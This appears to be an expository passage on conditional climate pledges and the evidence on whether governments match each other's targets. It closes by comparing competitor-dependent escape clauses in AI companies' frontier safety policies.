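The EU, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein all made higher targets depend on comparable efforts or reductions by other developed countries. Comparability was hard to judge, partly because countries measured their cuts from different years. Suppose Arvenia and Brenland, the invented countries from earlier, each emitted 100 units in 1990. By 2005 Arvenia's emissions had risen to 120 and Brenland's had fallen to 80. Both now promise to cut 17 per cent from 2005 levels. Arvenia will end up at 99.6, almost the same as in 1990, and Brenland at 66.4, a third lower. Whether their efforts are comparable depends on the base year, and each government can choose the one that makes its own cut look larger.

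The real pledges shifted in the same way, but by less. The Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, cites an analysis by small island states in which Australia's range of 5 to 25 per cent below 2000 levels becomes 2 to 22 per cent below 1990 levels.

A common starting year would still have left the choice of what to measure. Jotzo compared the Copenhagen pledges in several ways:

- In absolute terms, the main developed countries planned to cut emissions by about 15 per cent between 2005 and 2020, while the main developing countries planned to limit their growth to about 40 per cent.
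- In emissions per unit of economic output, most major countries in both groups planned reductions of 35 to 50 per cent.
- Measured against business as usual, the developing countries' cuts were broadly similar to those of the developed countries, and China's could be larger than the total for all developed countries.

A European minister could use the first comparison to say that China was not contributing adequately, while a Chinese minister could use the last to say that China was contributing more than Europe. Jotzo considered the economic cost of each target the most comprehensive measure, since it comes closest to what people mean by effort. But nobody can observe that cost, so it has to be estimated with a model, and each side can contest the model's assumptions about future growth, technology and fuel prices.

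Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013), in *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*, write that countries tend to invoke whichever principle of fairness favours them. A government that decides whether the condition for its own pledge has been met also has a financial reason to do this.

Copenhagen also left the accounting rules unsettled. According to a European Commission staff paper (2010), governments had not decided the legal nature of the targets, their total size, or how to count forests and credits bought abroad. A country with large forests could look far more or less ambitious depending on how they were counted, which is why Russia made its range of 15 to 25 per cent depend partly on "appropriate accounting" of its forests. More than two years after the pledges, governments were still asking for help comparing them, and in May 2012 the UNFCCC secretariat published a technical paper partly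 to compare developed countries' levels of effort (IISD, 2012).

The conditions were also circular, because the EU was waiting for countries like Australia to act and Australia was waiting for countries like those in the EU. They could all stay at their lower targets without breaking their pledges, like two countries that each promise 30 per cent if the other does the same.

### Could a better offer have broken the deadlock?

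Clearer wording would have helped only if other governments wanted what was offered. Underdal, Hovi and colleagues (2012) asked in *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* whether a conditional commitment by a major party such as the EU could induce the United States, China, India or Japan to do more. They estimated how much one party's emissions cut would change the cost of cutting for the others, then looked at how domestic politics affected how willing the EU and the United States were to contribute.

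They found that a cut by any of these parties lowers the others' costs and so widens the range of deals that all could accept. But the savings seemed too small to significantly change policy in any one country. Emissions trading could reduce the total cost further but would also move wealth between countries. Domestic politics made agreement harder because it tended to give extra weight to powerful groups that would lose from stricter policy.

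The EU's offer was modest. The agency's figures imply that the EU emitted about 5.7 billion tonnes in 1990, so the extra 10 percentage points came to roughly 0.57 billion tonnes a year, or about 1 per cent of world emissions. To secure that reduction, China or the United States would have had to change its energy policy, and its own economy would have borne the full cost.

Hovi and Skodvin, who both worked on the 2012 study, argue with Aakre that to change a free-rider's behaviour, an incentive must be credible and large enough that the country would rather do its part and receive the reward than do nothing and go without. Two similar factors mattered in the laboratory test of leaders' conditional promises described earlier. The EU's offer did poorly on both, because the reward was small and the threat to withhold it was doubtful when European emissions were already falling towards the higher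 target.

A conditional pledge might still work indirectly, by persuading voters abroad to press their governments for larger cuts. Aklin and colleagues found no support for this in a survey of more than 10,000 people in large emitting countries. They asked respondents how much their own country should cut emissions, and told them about an invented pledge by a foreign country. Conditional pledges did not raise the cuts that respondents wanted at home. Unconditional pledges raised them slightly when the pledge went beyond what the respondent had originally preferred. A finance minister weighing a real offer may reason differently from survey respondents reading about an invented one.

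### Triggers that anyone could count

Governments can write a precise trigger when they want one. The entry-into-force rules of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement left almost nothing to interpretation, and both were eventually met. Both rules required ratification by at least 55 parties and coverage of at least 55 percent of a defined emissions total, but they worked very differently.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including developed countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Iceland became the 55th country to ratify in May 2002. The emissions threshold was harder to reach, because the United States, which accounted for about 36 per cent of the total, had announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Russia accounted for about 17 per cent and the other developed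 countries together for about 47 per cent, so the treaty could not take effect unless Russia joined.

Russia held out "opportunistically", as Keohane and Oppenheimer put it, for favourable treatment on other international issues before ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, even though it could meet its own target without effort. In May 2004 it reached a deal with the EU on its application to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that the EU's flexibility in those talks would help the protocol's prospects. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005.

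Russia had leverage because the United States did not ratify. With the United States included, the other developed countries could have passed 55 per cent without Russia, and Russia's ratification would have mattered far less. When a threshold is set close to the total that is realistically available, any large country that holds out can keep the agreement from taking effect.

The Paris Agreement's rule for entry into force counted the emissions of the whole world. China produced about 20 per cent of the total used for the rule and the United States about 18 per cent. The remaining countries produced about 62 per cent, enough to bring the agreement into force, so no single country could block it. China and the United States joined the agreement together in September 2016, the EU's ratification in early October carried the total past the threshold, and the agreement entered into force on 4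 November, less than a year after its adoption.

Ratifying the Paris Agreement did not commit a government to any particular emissions cut, which also helps explain why countries ratified it so quickly. A threshold that triggered expensive cuts could be much harder to reach, even if it were just as easy to tell when it had been met.

### Why the clauses disappeared

The five parties in the table have not carried this form of pledge into the Paris era. Aklin and colleagues' 2023 list of more than 120 conditional pledges under the Paris Agreement quotes each country's target, and none of the quoted targets is explicitly conditional on emissions cuts by other countries. The stated conditions are usually finance, technology or other support. Many targets state no condition and only divide the cut into conditional and unconditional parts. Trinidad and Tobago refers only to a further reduction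 "achievable under certain conditions", and Tuvalu's conditional reductions are unspecified. Because the list quotes summaries of targets, a plan could still include a condition about other countries' action elsewhere. The list also predates the plans of 2025 and 2026.

In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) blame free-riding under the Paris Agreement on the unconditional nature of most NDCs, whereas Pauw and colleagues found conditions in four out of five. Both can be right if Heitzig and colleagues mean conditions on other countries' action. Conditions on finance are common, but they don't make one rich country's cuts depend on another's.

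In 2015 the EU and Norway each pledged to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent by 2030. Norway had once offered a 40 per cent cut by 2020, but only if the major emitters acted. The EU's plan for 2035 again contains a range, 66.25 to 72.5 per cent, this time because unfinished legal procedures in the European Parliament prevented a single figure, according to Courthouse News. The Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Proposing a new ambitious climate target for Norway* (2025) announced a proposed cut of at least 70 to 75 per cent by 2035, which the minister defended as a way to maintain momentum.

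The reasons wealthy governments stopped making conditional pledges must be partly inferred. Experience must have played some part, since the Copenhagen offers had produced no visible concessions. Most of the earlier conditions also depended on a single comprehensive deal that would set every country's target, and the Paris Agreement abandoned that approach. The duty to show the "highest possible ambition" makes such conditions harder for a rich country to defend as well.

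In another of Aklin and colleagues' experiments, people generally preferred their own government's pledge to be unconditional up to the level described as necessary to prevent dangerous warming. In most countries, they favoured a condition only on the last part of an already very ambitious pledge. Australia's pledge was close to the reverse, with an unconditional 5 per cent target and conditions on everything above it.

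### What one government can check about another today

A government that wanted to revive these clauses would have much better information than the EU had in 2010. China's most recent official emissions inventory under the UNFCCC was then for 1994. Under the Paris Agreement's transparency framework, countries now report every two years, and other governments can question each country after its expert review.

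This is enough to check some triggers. If Arvenia promised a deeper cut once Brenland's emissions had fallen 20 per cent below their 2020 level, it could look up the figure and read the reviewers' assessment of Brenland's methods. It could not get a ruling on whether Brenland had made a comparable effort, because the rules forbid the expert reviewers to make political judgements or to assess whether a country's NDC or domestic policies are adequate. Each country also chooses its own indicators of progress, so two accurate reports can still be hard to compare. Arguments about effort usually depend on what would have happened without a policy, which cannot be established from the reports.

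Reporting is also incomplete. Many parties submitted their first report late, and the second is due on 31 December 2026. The United States has left the agreement and no longer has to report, so a pledge that depended on American emissions would need another source of data.

Reporting delays are another problem when drafting a trigger. The latest emissions figures in a biennial report can normally be for two years before the report is due, or three years before for developing countries that need more time. If Arvenia's condition depended on Brenland's emissions in 2030, the official figure might not arrive until the end of 2032, leaving Arvenia three years to make the extra cuts by 2035. Arvenia's original condition, that other countries pass laws by the end of 2030, avoids that wait because anyone can read a law on the day it passes. But a law shows only what a government intends to do, and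 Arvenia would have to start cutting before it knew whether the others had followed through.

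## Evidence on whether governments match each other's climate pledges

Rich governments have largely stopped making their climate pledges depend on other countries' cuts, but they may still react to one another's pledges without stating this formally. The five-year cycle of the Paris Agreement relies on such reactions. Researchers have looked for them in successive rounds of pledges, laboratory games and opinion surveys. The two US withdrawals from the agreement also give researchers a chance to see how other governments react when a country leaves.

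### Three predictions

Suppose Brenland strengthens its target a year before Arvenia has to publish its next NDC. Arvenia might respond in one of three ways:

- It does less, because Brenland is now solving part of the problem. This is the free-riding response.
- It does more, because it no longer has to act alone. Political scientists call this conditional cooperation.
- It does not react, because its target depends on a contest between groups at home. Political scientists call this contest distributive conflict.

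The earlier example of two countries paying for a shared good shows how free-riding works. If Brenland pays 4 units, Arvenia does best by also paying 4. If Brenland raises its payment to 6, Arvenia does best by lowering its own to 3, so the total rises by only 1 unit, from 8 to 9.

Markets can strengthen this effect. When some countries burn less oil and coal, prices fall and other countries may burn more. Manufacturers in countries with lax climate rules can also take business from competitors in countries with stricter ones.

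Rowan (2025) explains in *From Gridlock to Ratchet* that fear of foreign competitors can also lead to conditional cooperation. A coal company will oppose climate policy whatever other countries do, because the policy threatens its existence, but a steel maker mainly worries about foreign rivals with lower costs. If Brenland's steel makers face similar rules, Arvenia's have less reason to resist, and the alliance between steel and coal may break up. A foreign pledge could therefore change the balance of power in Arvenia's politics.

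### The dispute over domestic conflict

The case for the third prediction comes mainly from Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with senior figures, and found the evidence for free-riding weak for such an influential theory. They reasoned that if free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would match each other's policies and do little until a treaty restrained free-riders, but they found neither pattern. In their account, governments try to satisfy fossil fuel companies and voters at home, who seem to "not care about reciprocal action".

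Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that standard models of free-riding predict neither of those patterns, so the absence of those patterns is not evidence against the models. In the earlier five-country example, for instance, Arvenia is a pure free-rider and does not match its neighbours, since it cuts nothing however many of them cut. In the two-country example, each country pays 4 without any agreement because it values the shared good enough to pay for some of it.

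Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that evidence for free-riding is still missing. Kennard and Schnakenberg appear to be right about the logic, but their argument defends the free-riding theory against one test without providing evidence for the theory. A theory that is compatible with governments reducing their efforts, not reacting, or making some voluntary effort is also difficult to refute.

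If a government ignores its peers' pledges, its behavior fits the domestic-conflict theory and some versions of the free-riding theory equally well. Cutting back when its peers pledge more would be better evidence for free-riding. If governments raise their pledges when their peers do, both theories are incomplete, at least in their simple forms.

### Pledges in 2015 and 2021

Rowan compared governments' pledges for the Paris conference in 2015 with their updates for the Glasgow conference in 2021. About 160 countries, accounting for roughly 94 per cent of global emissions, submitted updates before Glasgow. Many pledges were too vague to convert into numbers, which left 112 countries with usable targets in both rounds.

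In Rowan's data, 73 countries strengthened their climate targets, 9 held them constant and 30 weakened them, even though each pledge under the Paris Agreement is expected to go beyond the last. Rowan expressed every target as a percentage change from the country's 2010 emissions. On that scale, the median improvement among countries that strengthened their targets was 14 percentage points, and the median decline among those that weakened them was 40 points.

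For each country, Rowan calculated how ambitious its trading partners had been in 2015, weighting each partner by its share of the country's trade. Suppose Arvenia did 60 per cent of its trade with Brenland, which had promised a 30 per cent cut, and the rest with a country that had promised 10 per cent. The weighted average for Arvenia's partners would be 22 per cent. Rowan then tested whether countries with more ambitious partners set stronger targets in 2021 than countries with the same 2015 target but less ambitious partners. The partners had made their pledges six years earlier, so the new targets could not have caused those pledges.

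Countries whose partners had pledged more tended to set stronger targets. When the weighted average of partners' pledges was one percentage point higher, a country's 2021 target was 1.01 points stronger, with a margin of error from 0.40 to 1.63. The result was similar when Rowan counted only trade in energy-intensive goods such as steel, cement and chemicals, where fear of foreign competition should be greatest. It was also similar for countries that compete to sell the same goods in the same markets. The figure would have been negative if governments had responded to competitors' stricter targets by weakening their own.

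Trade itself may not explain this pattern, because countries that trade a lot with each other also tend to belong to the same international organisations. When Rowan repeated the analysis, weighting peers by shared memberships instead of trade, countries with more ambitious peers again tended to have stronger targets. When Rowan included both kinds of ties, the effect of shared memberships remained in all but one version of the model, while most of the apparent effect of trade disappeared and the rest was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

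Rowan suggests that governments that regularly deal with each other in organisations learn whose promises to believe. Their diplomats can ask about progress, and a government that breaks a climate promise may lose standing on other issues. This would be a form of diffuse reciprocity, since a government responds to a group of familiar partners without demanding an equal concession from each.

### Why similar pledges may have a common cause

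An effect of about one point for one point is surprisingly large. It would mean that, on average, a country strengthened its target by as much as its partners' earlier pledges exceeded those of other countries' partners. Some other influence probably contributed. Cheaper solar power could have led many governments to raise their targets at about the same time, especially those that already had ambitious neighbours. Governments might also copy a policy because they have seen it work elsewhere, a possibility Melnick raises.

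Geography is another possible cause. European countries, for example, trade heavily with each other, share many memberships and have similar domestic politics, and the members of the European Union share a single climate target. When Rowan allowed for differences between regions, the estimated effect of trade shrank and the effect of shared memberships stayed about the same, but neither was statistically significant by the usual standard. Rowan also calculated that an unmeasured factor as closely tied to the results as the 2015 targets would not eliminate the effect of shared memberships. This makes it less likely that a single unmeasured factor explains the whole effect, but it cannot show that governments were responding to each other.

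The study also covers only one update of the pledges and only what governments promised. A government can raise its target to impress its partners and then fail to act, so matching pledges need not lower emissions. Rowan ran a partial check by replacing peers' targets with the number of climate laws they had passed, and the link through shared memberships remained. But this test still used a country's own pledge as the outcome. The attempt described earlier to measure how the Paris Agreement changed emissions found no clear effect.

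Van Coppenolle (2025), in *The Power of Peers*, used a similar method and reached a different conclusion about which peers matter. The study covers up to 142 updated pledges and measures ambition by how much the world would warm if every country were equally ambitious. To allow for differences in circumstances, it judges each country by the principle of fairness that suits it best. Van Coppenolle then compared seven kinds of peers:

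| Peers with | Link between their first pledges and a country's updated pledge |
|---|---|
| The same region | More ambitious |
| Similar levels of democracy | More ambitious |
| Similar votes at the United Nations | More ambitious, but weaker evidence |
| The same income group | Less ambitious |
| Many shared organisations | No clear link |
| The same climate negotiating groups | No clear link |
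| Governments of similar ideology | No clear link |

The lack of a link through shared organisations contradicts Rowan's main explanation. The studies differ in how they measure ambition and define close partners. Rowan gave every country some weight, whereas Van Coppenolle counted only the quarter of countries with which a given country shared the most memberships. Still, a strong effect should not depend so heavily on such choices. Only the link with regional peers held up consistently when Van Coppenolle varied the analysis.

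The negative result for income groups could indicate free-riding, where a government does less when countries at a similar level of development do more. Van Coppenolle interprets it more cautiously, as evidence that countries in the same income group made different choices, with some raising their ambition when the others' average was low.

Peers' pledges also explained little of the variation between countries' updated pledges. A model with only domestic factors, such as income, democracy and fossil fuel revenue, accounted for 36 per cent of that variation. Adding each country's own first pledge raised this to 56 per cent, and then adding the pledges of regional peers raised it to 58 per cent. Together, the two studies provide some evidence of conditional cooperation and little of free-riding, but domestic factors and first pledges account for most of the variation in updated pledges.

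### Conditional cooperation in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid the problem of common causes by controlling what each player knows. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked players how much they would contribute to a common project for each amount that the others might contribute. They classified half of the players as conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and a third as free-riders. The game had only one round, so players could not give in the hope of a later reward.

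In a group with both types, conditional cooperators may stop cooperating when they see free-riders contributing little. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, observed this in the game mentioned earlier, in which players reviewed each other's pledges. They divided 195 students in Magdeburg into groups of five and gave each student 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every chip contributed earned €0.05 for each member of the group. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" was certain and cost each member €20. Above 50, each additional chip lowered the risk by 2 percentage points.

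Once a group had passed 50 chips, contributing a red chip therefore cost its owner €1 and gave each of the five players, including the owner, €0.45. This is close to the five-country example, where each unit cut costs 1 and gives every country 0.4. The group earned the most if everyone contributed all their chips, but each player individually earned the most by keeping them.

The students first proposed a group target and then pledged an amount. Neither the target nor the pledge was binding. They contributed in two stages, and between the stages they could see what others had given. In three versions of the game they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

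Students who graded each other before or after contributing proposed targets about 13 chips higher than those who did not grade. Higher targets were associated with higher pledges, but the effect on contributions was much weaker. Contributions rose most when students knew that grading would follow their final decisions. In that case they were 19 per cent higher than without grading, a borderline statistically significant difference, and the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 per cent. Grading before or between the contributions had no clear effect on how much students gave.

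Before anyone had contributed, students gave better grades for higher pledges. Once they knew the contributions, they gave worse grades for higher pledges when the contribution was the same, because the shortfall was larger. A review held soon after governments announce their pledges may therefore reward ambitious promises, while a later review can punish governments for missing them.

Expectations appeared to matter more than grades. Students contributed about 0.8 more chips for each extra chip they expected the others to contribute on average. This may be partly because generous people assume that others are generous too. But students who were willing to cooperate also cut back after seeing others give little. Barrett and Dannenberg defined free-riders as players who contributed 5 or fewer chips in the first stage. The 11 most successful groups had one free-rider between them, while the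 6 least successful groups had an average of 1.7 each.

Pledge-and-review can fail even when no one breaks a promise. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) ran a different game with 371 participants in Singapore. Players in groups of three chose how much to produce, and higher total production increased each player's risk of losing all earnings for the round in a disaster. If each player produced 20 units, the risk was 36 per cent and each could expect to earn about 154. If one player then raised production to 30, that player's expected earnings rose to 184 and the other two players' fell to 122.

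In some versions of the game, players pledged a limit on their production, voted on the whole set of pledges and decided individually whether to join the agreement. Some groups had automatic fines for exceeding a pledge. In others, players awarded one another reputation points, and the experimenters had a tree planted in the name of the player with the most. Most players joined the agreements and kept their pledges, but they had pledged too little, and none of the measures reduced emissions.

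The students in Magdeburg made large pledges and did not meet them. The players in Singapore met their pledges, but those pledges were small, so checking only whether countries met their targets would make the Singapore agreement look successful. Fines for missing a target do not solve this problem either, because a player can avoid them by choosing an easy target or staying out of the agreement.

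In a laboratory test of Harstad's model of pledge-and-review bargaining, players did better with pledge-and-review in every setting, although the model predicts that it helps only under uncertainty. The improvement lasted longest without uncertainty. The experimenters suggested that the rules let conditional cooperators safely test whether their partners would cooperate. Unlike governments under the Paris Agreement, the players could rely on the agreed pledges being carried out.

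These experiments provide good evidence that many people are conditional cooperators. They also show that conditional cooperation is not enough to make voluntary agreements work. A government must satisfy voters, courts and industries, so it may not behave like a student deciding how to spend a few euros.

### Whether voters want their governments to match others

In democracies, a government's willingness to respond to other countries depends partly on whether voters want it to. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, used surveys from 26 countries and found that most people wanted their country to act whatever others did. A 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries asked respondents whether their country should do as much as possible, even if others did less, or only as much as other countries. On average, 79 per cent chose the first option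 and 21 per cent the second, with support for the second ranging from 8 per cent in Portugal to 39 per cent in Turkey.

Two other sets of surveys asked about refusing to act as well:

| Percentage who wanted their country to | Act regardless of others | Not act regardless of others | Act only if others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank poll, average of 16 countries | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| World Bank poll, United States only | 73 | 13 | 12 |
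| Nine American surveys, 2002–2013 | 80 | 7 | 13 |

In the World Bank poll, another 3 per cent wanted their country to act only if others did not. The question was whether their country "would have a responsibility" to act if the Copenhagen talks failed, and this wording may have encouraged people to favour action. But the 2009 survey presented its two options more evenly and still found a large majority for acting regardless of what other countries did.

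Survey respondents can support climate action without paying for it, so Tingley and Tomz looked separately at people who expected climate policy to raise energy prices, about 60 per cent of the World Bank sample. In every country, these people were at least as likely as the rest to support action regardless of what other countries did. Expecting higher prices is still different from paying them, so the results may overstate how much voters would accept.

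Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 Americans what the United States should do if most other countries increased, maintained or reduced their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100 for a large increase in American use to 100 for a large reduction. The average was 53 if other countries stayed at current levels, and it was no lower if they increased their use. It was 64 if they made small cuts and just over 70 if they made large ones.

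A minority of Americans wanted to follow other countries' emissions cuts, but when other countries increased their emissions, about as many Americans wanted to make up for the increase as wanted to do less. Across all the questions, 55 per cent gave the same answer every time, 23 per cent consistently moved in the same direction as other countries and 5 per cent consistently moved in the opposite direction. The rest had no consistent pattern. The sample was more Democratic than the country, but Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to follow other countries.

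About 35 per cent of the sample chose a large American reduction, the highest option on the scale, in every case. The survey therefore could not show whether foreign cuts would have led these people to accept a larger reduction or a higher tax.

Other experiments, which asked people to judge hypothetical agreements, found more support for reciprocity. Bechtel and Scheve varied the cost per household and the number of participating countries in agreements shown to adults in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Rowan reports that people preferred agreements that included more countries and covered a larger share of global emissions. Tingley and Tomz reanalysed the data and found that people preferred broad agreements by about the same margin whatever the cost. Rowan also cites Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, who found that people were more supportive of cutting their own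 country's emissions when other countries had already reduced theirs.

By contrast, the Chinese survey experiment that Hovi and Skodvin summarise asked about the shift from Kyoto's reciprocal approach to the more unilateral one of Paris and found strong support for acting without reciprocity. Aklin and colleagues found mixed results, with foreign pledges raising support for cuts at home only when they were unconditional. They also found that a country asking for money or technology gained support abroad only when it combined its conditional pledge with an ambitious unconditional one.

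These findings can partly be reconciled, because a person can want climate action even if other countries refuse and still prefer an agreement that more of them have joined. Asking whether a country should act "regardless of others" measures the first preference, while comparing two agreements measures the second. The studies do disagree about how strongly foreign action affects what people will accept at home. Only some found a clear effect, and those mostly measured reactions to other countries' participation or past emissions cuts, not to conditional pledges.

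Taken literally, the surveys mostly support the prediction that governments need not react to each other. But where opinion is closely divided, the minority who want to match others could decide whether a policy passes. The surveys also show that few voters want their country to pollute more because others do, which helps explain why governments find it hard to threaten to cancel their own cuts, as Keohane and Oppenheimer expected.

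Voters seem readier to punish free-riders in ways that keep their own country's emissions cuts in place. Tingley and Tomz found significant support for economic sanctions and public criticism of polluting countries, especially those violating a treaty. Support for sanctions might fall, however, once the dispute raised prices or led to job losses.

### The first American withdrawal

A sudden change of policy in a large country can help separate governments' influence on each other from causes they share. The United States has twice left the Paris Agreement after a change of president, so foreign pledges were not the main reason for either decision. If other governments were conditional cooperators, they should have weakened their pledges in response. If they behaved as in the two-country free-riding model, they should have done more to make up for the loss. In that model, Arvenia raises its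 payment from 4 to 6 when Brenland's drops from 4 to 0. If domestic conflict drives climate policy, there should have been no general reaction.

President Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, and it took effect in November 2020. China and the European Commission did not wait for the United States to return before putting forward new targets. In September 2020, before the American election, China announced a goal of carbon neutrality by 2060, and the Commission proposed raising the EU's 2030 target from 40 to at least 55 per cent below 1990 levels.

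Japan and Canada behaved more like conditional cooperators. In April 2021, soon after rejoining the agreement, the United States held a climate summit and promised to cut its emissions by 50 to 52 per cent from 2005 levels by 2030. At the same summit, Japan raised its target from 26 per cent to 46 per cent below 2013 levels, and Canada raised its target from 30 per cent to 40–45 per cent below 2005 levels. Canada had long paid close attention to American targets. Rowan cites a report that Canada's negotiators in the Kyoto talks were told to aim for a target one percentage point from the American one.

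In Australia and Brazil, domestic politics seems to have mattered more than other countries' actions. Australia kept its 2030 target for cutting emissions at 26 to 28 per cent in 2021, even though the United States had rejoined the Paris Agreement, and raised it to 43 per cent only after a change of government in 2022. Van Coppenolle notes that Brazil restored its 2015 pledge under President Lula, after critics had accused his predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro, of weakening it. The responses to the first American withdrawal therefore give some support to both explanations, conditional cooperation in some countries and domestic conflict in others.

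### The second withdrawal and the 2035 pledges

Trump ordered the second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, while governments were preparing their targets for 2035. A month earlier, the previous administration had pledged to cut emissions by 61 to 66 per cent from 2005 levels.

Almost any new target is higher than the last because governments have five more years to reach it. A fairer test is whether a country's emissions would fall at least as fast as a straight line from its 2030 target to net zero in 2050 would require. On that line, a country closes a quarter of the remaining gap to net zero by 2035. The table applies this test to the headline targets in five parties' NDCs.

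| Party and base year | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 | Cut by 2035 on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 1990 | 68% | 81% | 76% |
| European Union, 1990 | 55% | 66.25–72.5% | 66.25% |
| Japan, 2013 | 46% | 60% | 59.5% |
| Australia, 2005 | 43% | 62–70% | 57% |
| Canada, 2005 | 40–45% | 45–50% | 55–59% |

The United Kingdom and Australia promised faster cuts than the straight line, Japan stayed close to it, and the low end of the EU's range falls exactly on it. Only Canada's target fell well short of it. None of the five published a lower target for 2035 than for 2030.

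Britain's climate advisers recommended 81 per cent in October 2024, before Trump's election, and the government adopted their figure after it. Canada announced its target in December 2024, after the election but while the United States was still in the agreement. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, so it had reason to worry about being undercut. But its government also faced strong opposition at home to its carbon tax, so either concern could explain its weak target.

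Australia is another ambiguous case. In 2024 its Climate Change Authority consulted on a target of cutting emissions by 65 to 75 per cent by 2035, but it eventually recommended 62 to 70 per cent, which the government accepted in September 2025. The American withdrawal may have contributed to the lower target, but so may new estimates of what Australia could achieve.

After the United States began its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, China promised for the first time to reduce its total greenhouse gas emissions, by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. This cut is modest for a country with such large emissions. *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet* reports that India raised all three of its numerical targets, but argues that the agreement's rules still let countries loosen the real limit on their emissions from one pledge to the next.

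A government can strengthen its target for emissions per unit of economic output and still let its total emissions rise. Suppose Brenland promises to cut this ratio by 45 per cent by 2030 and by 47 per cent by 2035. If its economy grows by 6 per cent a year between those dates, it can raise its total emissions by about 29 per cent and still meet the stronger target. Counting how many governments raised their headline numbers therefore exaggerates how much they responded to one another.

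Together, the new pledges did little to reduce expected warming. In its 2025 report, UNEP lowered its estimate by about 0.3°C, but it attributed 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in its methods and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. Participation did hold up. The COP 31 Presidency counted new plans from 167 parties in its draft closing text for the Antalya talks, and the other donors stayed in the coal partnerships with South Africa and Indonesia.

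Most governments therefore neither retaliated against the United States nor clearly made up for its missing cuts. This most closely fits the domestic conflict explanation, although the ratchet also made it awkward for them to publish weaker targets. Nobody can observe what these governments would have pledged if the United States had stayed. Other events may also have affected their pledges. WRI, an environmental research organisation, points to military conflicts and deepening trade disputes as strains on climate cooperation in the same period.

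Researchers could learn more by repeating Rowan's analysis with the 2035 pledges. If governments respond to their closest partners, the countries with the strongest ties to the United States should have raised their targets least, after allowing for region and their own changes of government. Canada fits that pattern, but Japan, another close partner, does not.

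## Clauses about competitors in AI companies' safety policies

Several AI companies make some of their safety measures depend on what their rivals do, a kind of condition that rich governments have largely dropped from their climate pledges. The companies state these conditions in frontier safety policies, which set out how they will handle dangerous abilities in their most advanced ("frontier") models. Most of the conditions are escape clauses, which let a company do less if a rival is careless. Anthropic had an escape clause until February 2026, when it switched to promises that work mostly as matching clauses.

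### What a frontier safety policy contains

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these policies.

Such a policy consists largely of if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to what the company's own models can do. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Its safeguards for these models include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It also protects the models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, against theft. Anthropic put these safeguards into effect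 in May 2025.

Companies added clauses about rivals because the benefit of a safeguard can depend on what others do. Suppose a company spends six months making sure its model won't help with biological weapons, and a rival then releases an equally capable model without that protection. Attackers can use the rival's model, so the first company has prevented much less harm than it hoped, and it has lost six months of sales.

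Other safeguards keep more of their value whatever rivals do. For instance, a company that monitors its own AI systems for sabotage reduces a danger inside its own business even if its competitors are careless.

### Escape clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with policies that the other four companies published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often.

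| Company | Trigger | Judge | Response | If the trigger is not met | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | May lower its own safeguards | Keeps its safeguards | Escape |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind | May hold back some of its own | Follows its framework | Escape |
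| Meta | The same dangerous ability is already available elsewhere | Meta | May treat its model as adding little risk | Withholds the model or stops work on it | Implied escape |
| xAI | None in its numerical limits | – | – | Applies the limits | Neither |
| Anthropic | It has a clear lead, or all close rivals have strong safety | Anthropic | Delays its models as needed | Uses its own judgement | Mostly matching |

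OpenAI has the most precise escape clause. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's leaders decide, with advice from an internal safety group.

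The last requirement limits how far companies could lower their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI may drop to 4, but not to 3 or below. A third company with the same clause may then cite OpenAI's 4 and drop to 5. Each company with this clause must stay above the one it cites, so the least careful developer sets a floor for the rest. In practice, safeguards have no common score, and OpenAI would have to compare its own measures with a rival's, which it mostly doesn't know.

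The requirement about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because each of ten companies could correctly find that lowering its own safeguards would add only slightly to the danger, even though the danger would grow a great deal if all ten did so. Governments can reason the same way about their emissions.

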